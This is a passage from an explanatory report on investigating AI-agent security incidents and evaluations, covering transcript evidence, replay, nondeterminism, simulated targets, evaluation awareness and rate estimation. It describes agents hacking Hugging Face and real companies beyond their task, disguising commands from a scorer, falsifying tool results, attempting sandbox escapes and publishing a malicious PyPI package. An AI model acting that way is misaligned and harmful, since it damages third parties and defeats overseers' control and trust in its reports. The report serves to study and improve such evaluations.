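The agents that attacked Hugging Face were often much more direct about going beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues quote one that noted the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. They checked for this in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they could tell that such admissions were common but could not estimate how common.

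People generally give more weight to an admission against interest, a statement that harms the person who makes it, because few people invent facts to their own disadvantage. The best way to apply this idea to a model is to ask how much more likely it would be to produce such an admission if it had registered that it was exceeding its task than if it hadn't.

Suppose a model that had registered the problem would write "this is outside my scope" 30% of the time, and one that hadn't would write it 2% of the time. Finding that sentence in the record multiplies the odds that the model had registered the problem by 15. Now suppose an honestly mistaken model would write "this is only a simulation" 90% of the time, and a model looking for an excuse would write it 60% of the time. Finding that sentence multiplies the odds that the model was honestly mistaken by only 1.5. These numbers are also invented,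 but they show that a self-justifying statement is weak evidence because an investigator would expect to read it in either case.

An admission and an excuse can occur in the same passage and deserve different weights. The phrase "Outside intended scope" is good evidence that the agent had identified the limit. "Task impossible, peers doing it" is evidence of the reason it gave for ignoring the limit, and that reason needs the same testing as Mythos 5's statements about a simulation. The Mythos 5 transcript also contains an admission. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it argued against that conclusion.

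The comparison with human witnesses fails in several ways. A person who confesses usually expects to be punished. The OpenAI agents went to great lengths to disguise their commands from a scorer they expected to read them, but seemed unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. If the agents didn't expect anyone to read their reasoning, it is more like a private notebook than a confession. Having no reader to mislead would still make the reasoning more credible, but that support would disappear if a later model learned that its reasoning counts against it.

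Models also concede readily under questioning. Opus 4.7 initially said in 75% of samples that it was authorised to attack the real company. After the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. When the researchers placed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in transcripts that other models had produced, they admitted bias almost every time, even though they hadn't done the reasoning themselves. An admission a model wrote unprompted before acting is therefore much better evidence than one an investigator obtained afterwards.

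A human witness describes an event from memory, whereas a chain of thought comes before the action and can influence it, as the 100% stopping rate in the table shows. The chain of thought can therefore help cause the action as well as describe its cause. An investigator can also change it and rerun the scenario, which a court cannot do with a witness.

### Wording for an incident report

An incident report can avoid most of these problems by separating what the model wrote from what the writer infers. The following wordings fit the evidence in these cases.

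| Claim that goes too far | Wording the record supports |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 believed that PyPI was simulated. | Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. Adding signs that it was real changed these statements more than its actions. |
| Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. | Mythos 5 wrote at action 81 that PyPI resembled the real internet, then dismissed this at action 82 and continued. |
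| Opus 4.7 attacked because it thought it had permission. | Opus 4.7 treated the company as part of the exercise. In edited replays, notices prohibiting access sharply reduced or stopped its actions, which supports this as a cause. |
| Mythos 5 secretly doubted the simulation. | Two interpretability tools gave weak signs of unstated doubt, and neither is conclusive. |
| The agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was wrong. | In the transcripts sampled, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. |

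The report should give the action number for each statement it relies on and make clear whether the model wrote it unprompted or in reply to a question. It should also mark paraphrases. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest, marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, and noted where they weren't sure what the original meant.

Verbs such as "realised" and "recognised" need the same care as "believed", because they also describe a state of mind. In July, Anthropic wrote that the internal research model stopped its attack after it "realized" that the host had no connection to the exercise. The transcript supports the narrower claim that the model wrote that it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope, and stopped attacking it.

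## What does re-running a logged evaluation add?

An investigator can re-run a logged evaluation by feeding the recorded outputs back through the software, executing the recorded commands again, or asking the model for new outputs. Anthropic's edited replays of its incident transcripts are one example. People call all of these "replay", but they confirm different things.

### Replay, re-execution and fresh sampling

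A strict replay reuses the stored model outputs and tool results, without calling the model again, and checks that everything computed from them comes out as before. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for restricting what tool-using agents can do, uses this method and counts a replay as successful only if every deterministic field matches. *NovaFabric* has a similar mode that ends with an error if the replay diverges from the recording.

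In the invented trace of the lost access code, a replay would confirm that the scorer marks "ORCHID-7" correct when it receives that answer. A tester could also use it to see whether a repaired scorer would have given a different result. But a replay does not check whether the stored records are accurate. If an agent falsified a tool result, as some did in the OpenAI incident, the replay will reproduce the false result.

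Re-execution runs the recorded commands again in a restored copy of the original environment. This would expose a falsified result, because a clean container would return the command's real output. Re-execution can also record activity that the original logs missed. The harness log of the invented trace showed no outside contact, but an investigator who reran the restore script while monitoring the network would see it try to connect. The investigator must first block the connection or redirect it to a stand-in, so that the rerun does not attack a real system again.

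Fresh sampling calls the model again, from the start of the task or from a point in the transcript. Only this method provides evidence of how often a model behaves in a certain way. It's a poor test of whether the log is genuine, because a model can easily act differently the second time. *NovaFabric* calls re-running an agent "a new experiment, not a reproduction", and *PACE* reports such runs separately as non-deterministic replications.

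The investigator also has to decide what the tools will return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun using a live tool whose data has changed tests something different from one using a frozen copy of the old response. Frozen responses don't cover commands missing from the recording, so longer reruns need a working or simulated environment. The paper also compares repeated runs by their decisions, the set of tools used and the order of use, since runs can match on one and differ on another. An incident report that says a model "did the same thing again" should therefore specify whether the model chose the same target, issued the same commands or caused the same kind of harm.

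### Why the same prompt gives a different run

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Saving the random seed makes the picks repeatable. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the randomness by always taking the most likely token. The output can still vary on a shared server with either method.

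The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result:

`(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0`

`0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1`

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of addition changes between requests. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The code adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token.

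The lab gave an open Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

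Those answers were only 1,000 tokens long, whereas many transcripts in the OpenAI incident had several million. A single different command also changes what the tools return. It is therefore practically impossible to repeat such a run exactly on an ordinary shared server.

Deterministic servers exist, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes instead that a verifier periodically recompute recent tokens and that the server go back if they don't match. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem. However, Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still differ between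 hardware types and software versions.

For an investigator, exact repetition is mainly useful for checking authenticity. If a developer loaded the named model with the recorded settings, gave it the logged input and got the logged text back token for token, that would be strong evidence that this model wrote the text and that nobody edited it. The match would not show how often the model behaves that way, because it repeats the same random draw. A mismatch on an ordinary server would prove little, since rounding could have caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports the share of actions that match instead of claiming that a run is reproducible. It also found that a model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, repeats exactly.

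### Environments that have changed

The four incidents at Anthropic show how much a rerun can depend on details outside the model. In the internal research model's run, the model started looking elsewhere only after the target machine shut down automatically at 24 hours. A rerun in which the target stayed up might never reach the same situation.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task then and seven more times later, but a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. Anyone who reran the test on a repaired harness might see the model quit and could wrongly conclude that the logged attack was a fluke. Anthropic tested something similar with the internal research model by adding an instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty. With that instruction, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering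 that its target was gone.

Real systems also change between runs, sometimes because of the runs themselves. While attacking the real company, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there, so an earlier run may have influenced a later one. Testers can't reset a website they don't control to its earlier state.

### What to preserve

*PACE* records the settings and versions used in its experiments, including the code revision, the container image identifier, the model revision, the seed and the judge's prompt. An incident investigator needs most of these and several more.

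| What to keep | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint (the saved weights of the exact version) | A later version with the same public name may behave differently |
| Sampling settings, seed, serving software and hardware type | Each can change which token comes next |
| Full prompts, model outputs and tool results | A replay needs the contents, and a hash can't be turned back into them |
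| Container image, with snapshots taken during the run | Commands may depend on files the agent created or changed |
| Tool and harness versions, including faulty ones | A repaired abort command could change the outcome |
| Network configuration, including name lookups and routes | It determines which systems the model could reach |
| Time limits and scheduled shutdowns | They can remove a target in the middle of a run |
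| Scorer, with its model and prompt if it has them | A changed scorer can give the same run a different result |

The *PACE* list has no separate field for the network configuration, which mattered in all four Anthropic incidents. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a replay tool for testing agents, warns that full recordings may contain secrets or personal data. The tool removes these before saving anything. That is sensible for routine testing, but after a break-in, a stolen password may be part of the evidence, and a recorded login won't work without it. An evaluator could keep an encrypted original with restricted access and give most reviewers a redacted copy.

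### When nobody can query the model

OpenAI's internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't access it either. Wijk and colleagues could use only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so.

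They therefore couldn't test the reasons the agents gave. One agent wrote that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The natural test would be to restart that agent just before it read the message board, remove the messages about the attack, and see whether it still joined in. Without the model, the conclusions about why most of the agents acted rest on what those agents wrote and did.

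Restricting access to the model was a reasonable precaution. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so the company could presumably restore it in an isolated environment for a supervised test.

A different model would be a poor substitute for the original in a re-run. Anthropic restarted nine models from the point where its internal research model had backed off. Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of attempts, the internal model in 5.5%, Mythos 5 in less than 1%, and the other six in none. Results from experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol would likewise apply mainly to that model.

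### The internal research model's lucky stop

Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in the logged run, but it stopped in only 5.5% of new attempts from the same point, each covering up to ten actions. Someone with only the log would have judged the model much too favourably.

An earlier mistake in the log was more typical. When the researchers replayed the stage in which the model had wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Reading the log alone couldn't have shown that this mistake was common and the good decision was rare.

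The original stop wasn't necessarily a freak event, though. The researchers chose this point because the model had stopped there, and a model with many small chances to stop may well take one of them eventually. Suppose every further block of ten actions gave it a new, independent 5.5% chance. The probability that it would stop within 100 actions would be:

`1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43`

Within 400 actions it would be about 90%. At the other extreme, each attempt might settle early into a pattern of stopping or continuing, and the probability would then stay at 5.5% however long the run lasted. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely. Running the new attempts for several hundred actions instead of ten would help distinguish the two.

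### From runs to a rate

An exact 95% interval shows how much a small number of runs can establish. It excludes a rate if a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have had less than a 2.5% chance. If a model attacks in its only run, the chance of that result is simply the true rate, p, so any rate from 2.5% to 100% remains possible. If it attacks in none of 20 runs, the upper limit comes from:

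`(1 − p)^20 = 0.025`

`p = 1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.168`

This is a little higher than the 15% from the 3/n rule used for search samples, because that rule puts the whole 5% on one side.

| Attacks and runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 in 1 | 0% | 0% to 97.5% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 4 in 40 | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% |
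| 4 in 400 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |

These intervals assume that nobody chose the runs because of their outcome, so the method can't be applied to the four logged Opus 4.7 runs, which Anthropic listed because they contained the attack. It would give an interval of about 40% to 100% even if the model attacked in only 1% of all its runs. To calculate a rate, Anthropic would need the total number of runs of that evaluation under the same conditions, including those in which the model found the flag, gave up or never looked outside. Its assessment doesn't give that total.

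Results from resampling from the middle of a transcript apply only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 50 reached a real company's system and the model continued the attack in 94.5% of those runs, the overall rate would be about 1.9% (0.02 × 0.945). An investigator needs to know both how often runs reach that point and how often the model then continues, and estimating the first requires runs from the start.

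Taking more samples from the same point also adds less information than it seems to. Anthropic warns that repeated answers from the same actions are highly correlated. For example, suppose researchers take 20 samples from each of ten points, and two samples from the same point have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average across such points, their 200 samples are worth only about 19 independent ones:

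`200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19`

Sampling from new points would add more information, and starting new runs would add more still. Anthropic later started new runs in a simulated replication, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the 150 runs. The exact confidence interval is about 75% to 88%, but it applies only to the simulated scenario.

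## What can be concluded when the targets were mocked or simplified?

Mythos 5's 82% rate comes from a test that simulated the internet, the companies and the people. Even a fully accurate log of such a test can be poor evidence of what the model would do on a real network.

A mocked target stands in for a real system and returns prepared or generated responses. A simplified target is a working system that lacks features of the real one, such as defenders, other users or network links. Testers use both kinds of target because such targets are safe and easy to reset.

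### One log line, five kinds of target

Suppose a log shows that an agent ran a command to publish a software package and received the reply "upload successful". What this entry proves depends on what produced the reply.

| Target | What produces the reply | What "upload successful" proves |
|---|---|---|
| Responses invented by a language model | A second model that plays the package registry | The agent issued the command. No software checked or stored the package |
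| Stub with fixed replies | A short program with prepared answers | The command reached the stub. A broken package might have got the same answer |
| Isolated replica | Real registry software on a closed network | The package was valid enough for that software, and the replica stored it |
| Range (a practice network of several machines) without defenders or other users | Registry software inside that network | The same as for the replica, and other records may show a practice machine installing the package. Nobody was there to notice it |
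| Live system | The public registry | If the reply is genuine, strangers could download the package |

The Mythos 5 incident illustrates how much a replica can leave out. According to Anthropic, the model took more than a thousand actions between deciding to upload the package and publishing it, mostly because of PyPI's registration checks. A replica that let anyone upload could have returned "upload successful" after a few actions. Its log would contain no evidence that the model would persist through those checks, or that PyPI would soon remove the package.

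A target can also be realistic in some respects and simplified in others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tests in which models attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An exploit that works in these tests will probably work on the same version of the product elsewhere. But the result is weak evidence about whether the model could breach a company whose security team is watching that product. Even expert-level hacking challenges test skills in isolation, as UK AISI notes, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines.

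### What a stand-in can get wrong

An attack on a closed target harms nobody, so its log is evidence about the model, not about damage. The log can also mislead readers about whether the attack would have worked on a real target. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into other people's software. The model won trust with harmless contributions and supportive comments from invented accounts, and the simulated reviewer approved its code. In UK AISI's earlier test on the live internet, Mythos 5 tried something similar on a real maintainer, who refused. The comparison isn't clean because the models and projects differed, but the success rate in the simulation partly measures how easy the simulated reviewer is to fool.

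A stub can also produce false failures. If its author prepared replies for only ten commands, a valid eleventh may get an error, and the model will look less capable than it is. An investigator can check for both kinds of mistake by running the logged command against the real software in a closed environment.

Mistakes in a large range are harder to find. In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates a research company's network and has no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router misconfiguration let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network,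 so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The Zero Energy logs are good evidence that the models can take over such a network from the inside, but not that they could have got in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. If it had the same head start, the mistake weakens the comparison between models much less than it weakens any claim about how secure a hardened network is.

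Ranges have also tended to lack defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of traditional hacking challenges, and describes building ranges that include defensive tools. In April 2026, UK AISI still considered its ranges easier targets than real networks. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

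Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but it had no security team or incident response. The testers also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly on their virtual machines. Switching it off may have made the task easier, since the models' goal was to recover an administrator's password hash.

The absence of defenders matters more in a long attack. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, which would have given a real security team time to react. But the models may have had little reason to hide, so the noisy actions in the log may understate how stealthy they could have been.

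Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so a simplified target isn't always easier to attack.

Simulated people can also distort evidence about permission. In the supply-chain simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, and the model might then have stopped.

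An investigator should therefore count attacks that followed such a reply separately from attacks where the model never asked. But unclear permission can't explain all the attacks. UK AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Some tasks also leave the model no honest way to succeed. Anthropic's replication uses a hacking challenge whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. This is a fair test of what a model does when stuck, but the resulting rate applies only to such situations, and Anthropic doesn't know how often they arise in ordinary use.

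UK AISI accidentally created a similar situation in its live-internet test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### What the simulated and live tests found

For its replications, Anthropic used an automated auditor, which builds a simulated environment and tries to elicit bad behaviour from the tested model. In the hacking challenge, the researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. A second scenario consisted of software and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing a simulated sandbox boundary. The last was a simplified version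 of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits made easy so that it would measure willingness more than skill.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking challenge | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |

The ranking of the models changes with the scenario. Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst in the hacking challenge, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in a third of its hacking runs and never tried to escape. One scenario is not enough to measure a model's general tendency to overstep. Anthropic is wary of ranking the models precisely because the results depend on how the auditor works.

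Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and this variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This shows that the scenario can lead to an attack, which makes the zeros in the last column more informative, since a badly built scenario might never lead any model to attack. The zeros still don't show that the other models would not attack in a much longer run alongside hundreds of other agents.

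UK AISI ran its supply-chain simulation in a sandbox with no internet access and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) switched off. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI describes this as more frequent unsanctioned activity than in previous OpenAI models. According to Punto Informatico, GPT-6 Astra proposed its attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. Its rate therefore shows what the model does once other approaches have failed, not how often it would reach that point by itself.

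In July, UK AISI ran a test on the live internet that compared an existing range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

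Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 43 runs therefore weren't independent trials, so the true uncertainty is larger than the exact 95% interval for 9 in 43, which is 10% to 36%.

Several tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results illustrate how much a rate depends on the set-up. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the model's rate of attempted cheating in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives its results in a large simulation that OpenAI ran.

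| Test | What counts | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks | A warning flag of severity three or higher | 73 flags, or about one per 740 tasks |
| UK AISI's ranges with live internet | Unsanctioned action on the internet | 1 in 35 runs (2.9%) |
| UK AISI's simulated supply chain | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| UK AISI's cyber evaluations | An attempt to reach the goal by out-of-scope or prohibited means | 12.6% |

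Each test counts something different and offers different opportunities for misbehaviour, so none of these figures is the model's general rate of misbehaviour. Even the ranking of two models can change between tests. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation (34 against 73), but completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol in UK AISI's simulation.

Both results can be right because they come from different settings. The flagged actions in OpenAI's simulation included workplace offences such as using a service credential to read Slack messages and bypassing a safeguard in a deployment script. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports better behaviour in realistic browsing and professional settings. UK AISI put the model in a hacking test where other approaches had failed. An incident report that cited only one result would mislead readers about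 whether the newer model is safer.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. The prompt of a hacking challenge often makes the test obvious. In that case, it matters more whether the model thinks the systems and people it encounters are real.

Anthropic examined the reasoning in the harmful runs of its simulated hacking challenge. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they had expressed the correct belief that the environment was simulated.

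A sceptic might dismiss the rates entirely, because harming a simulated person hurts nobody and some of the signs of simulation were real. For example, a language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and they could read as machine-written. The best reply is that models also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did with PyPI. If a model will attack anything it considers simulated, the danger depends on how often it makes that mistake.

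Anthropic's replays give a rough idea of that error rate. The researchers put nine models into the incident transcripts just before a decisive step and asked whether the systems were real. On the transcripts from Mythos 5 and the internal research model, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers, respectively. The rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were between about 0% and 22%. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, nearly every model's rate was at or near 100%.

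All the systems in these transcripts were real. The error rate ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the model and the situation. The transcripts come from runs that had already gone wrong, and most of the models were reading another model's reasoning, so the figures may not apply to ordinary runs.

Counting mentions of a simulation can miss cases where a model assumes its targets are part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Researchers should therefore record separately whether a model thinks its target is real and whether it thinks the owner has agreed to the attack.

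A model may also pick up clues without mentioning them. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, and inferred who one of the human operators was.

The evidence from UK AISI's live test is weaker. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the institute had only the developers' summaries of the models' reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original reasoning. The passage Willison quotes from UK AISI's technical report leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

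A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. Anthropic warns that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better in them, which would make the results understate the risk. In Anthropic's own replication, models caused severe harm only when they thought that at least the people were fake, so the measured rates may be too high. An investigator who knows that a model recognised a test therefore still can't tell from this whether to adjust the rate up or down.

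Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, possibly because many of their training environments are simulated. The company checked a group of training tasks on mock websites and applications for reckless or dishonest acts that the model justified by saying the environment was simulated. Late in training, Mythos 5 did this in about 0.14% of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in about 0.022%.

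### From a simulated rate to a range for real cases

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 30% of cases when it thinks the setting is simulated, and would think so in half of all real cases. Its rate of harmful action in real cases would be:

`real rate = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × r`

Here r is the rate when the model correctly thinks the setting is real. If the test provides no information about r, it could be anything from 0 to 1:

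`lowest: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15`

`highest: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65`

So the real rate is between 15% and 65%. This range assumes that the 30% figure also applies to real cases that the model mistakes for simulations, although real cases may offer different opportunities or clearer warnings. It also assumes that both input figures are exact. The share of real cases that a model misjudges is especially hard to measure because nobody can safely let models act freely on real systems.

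Many people would also assume that a model is no more harmful when it thinks the setting is real. In that case r is at most 30%, which narrows the range considerably.

| Share of real cases the model takes for simulated | Range if r could be anything | Range if r is at most 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% to 93% | 3% to 30% |
| 50% | 15% to 65% | 15% to 30% |
| 90% | 27% to 37% | 27% to 30% |

A simulated test is therefore most informative about a model that often mistakes real systems for simulated ones. If the model nearly always recognises real systems as real, the conclusion depends almost entirely on r.

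Anthropic's published rates can't be used directly in the formula. Opus 5's 31% is a share of all its runs, while the formula needs the share among runs in which the model thought the setting was simulated. If it thought so in 90 of its 150 runs (the 90 is invented), the rate within those runs would be about 52% (0.31 / 0.6), because all the severe harm occurred in them. The lower limit would then rise from about 15% to 26%.

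The other 60 runs would then contain no severe harm, so r would be at most about 5% by the 3/n rule. The upper limit would be 28% (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.05), giving a range of only 26% to 28%. That range would apply only to real cases resembling Anthropic's impossible challenge, and only if the model believed what it said about the setting. Still, publishing the number of runs in which the model called the setting simulated would make the test much more useful.

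### Live networks behind a "no internet" prompt

A log can also make a live target look simulated. In the Anthropic incidents, the prompts ruled out internet access, so someone who classified the targets by reading the prompts would have recorded every target as simulated.

Checking the agent's own container might not have revealed the mistake. Anthropic explains that the internal research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the target machines, which had access, and that the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that opened a connection to the outside. In these cases, a test connection from the agent's container at the start of the run could easily have failed, wrongly suggesting that the network was isolated. The investigator therefore needs records that cover the whole exercise network.

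| Record | What it could have exposed |
|---|---|
| Network settings of every machine, including targets and gateways | Target machines with a route to the internet |
| List of the credentials in the exercise and what each one opens | A login that gives access to an outside connection |
| Settings and logs for name lookups | A fictional company's name leading to a real public address |
| Test connections from every machine before the run | An open route that the settings don't mention |
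| Connection logs from the outer edge of the exercise network | Traffic to public addresses, whichever machine sent it |

The connection logs are the most useful because they show routes nobody anticipated. UK AISI discovered its incident this way on July 28, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. The alert came from general monitoring, and UK AISI says monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

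An outgoing connection doesn't by itself show what went wrong. Lowenstein Sandler distinguishes OpenAI's containment failure, Anthropic's configuration error and UK AISI's deliberate decision to allow internet access. The connection logs could look much the same in all three cases, so the investigator also needs a record, made before the run, of what the testers intended to allow.

The prompt in UK AISI's test identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but according to OpenAI it didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. The agents were allowed to connect to an outside site, and only their actions there went beyond their authorisation.

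Clearer wording might not have been enough. Punto Informatico reports that in UK AISI's later simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out its attack even though the instructions indicated that there was no internet connection. It faced much the same contradiction as the models in the Anthropic incidents and, like them, didn't always stop.

### When to simulate, and what to disclose

Despite these gaps, simulation is often the right choice, mainly because a live test can hurt people. In UK AISI's most serious run, a human reviewer kept malicious code out of a public project. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

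Simulation also gives researchers more control. UK AISI could rewrite the scope in its supply-chain test and see whether the attacks stopped, which nobody can do with a past live incident. Researchers can reset a simulated network between runs, so no agent inherits accounts from an earlier run, and they can repeat the test enough times to estimate how often a behavior occurs.

Simulation is much weaker at revealing failures that nobody has thought of. Anthropic and UK AISI both drew on past incidents. Before those incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

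Simulation is therefore best used to compare models and test explanations. Claims about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use require evidence from monitoring that use.

Readers of a log can judge what the target was like only if the testers describe the target. Inspect records the type of sandbox and its configuration file, but these don't necessarily describe the systems the agent attacks. The following details would fill the gaps described above.

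| What to disclose about the target | Example |
|---|---|
| What produced each reply: a named model and its prompt, a stub, real software or a live service | A Claude model wrote the tool results in Anthropic's longer replays |
| Which defences were present, missing or switched off | Zero Energy had protection on its machines but no security team |
| Who or what played the people, and any automatic replies | UK AISI's automated reply told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement |
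| What the prompt stated about scope and internet access, and whether it was true | Anthropic's prompts wrongly ruled out internet access |
| Whether a valid solution existed, and who had checked | Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly implied that there was none |
| Where the model started, and what history it received | GPT-6 Astra received a summary of failed attempts |
| How often the model called the target simulated, in harmless runs as well as harmful ones | Anthropic gave percentages only for harmful runs |
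| Faults that the testers discovered after the run | The router misconfiguration in Zero Energy |

Testers should keep this description out of the prompt and out of any file the model can read, because a label such as "stub" would reveal that the target is simulated. A harness that runs outside the sandbox can add the description to the log without the model seeing it.

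## What must be kept and reported after an incident?

Outsiders can examine an evaluation log, or a description of its target, only if the developer still has it and hands it over. Several laws adopted by December 2026 deal with AI incidents, but few of their provisions concern logs, and none of them clearly covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The rules in force or adopted

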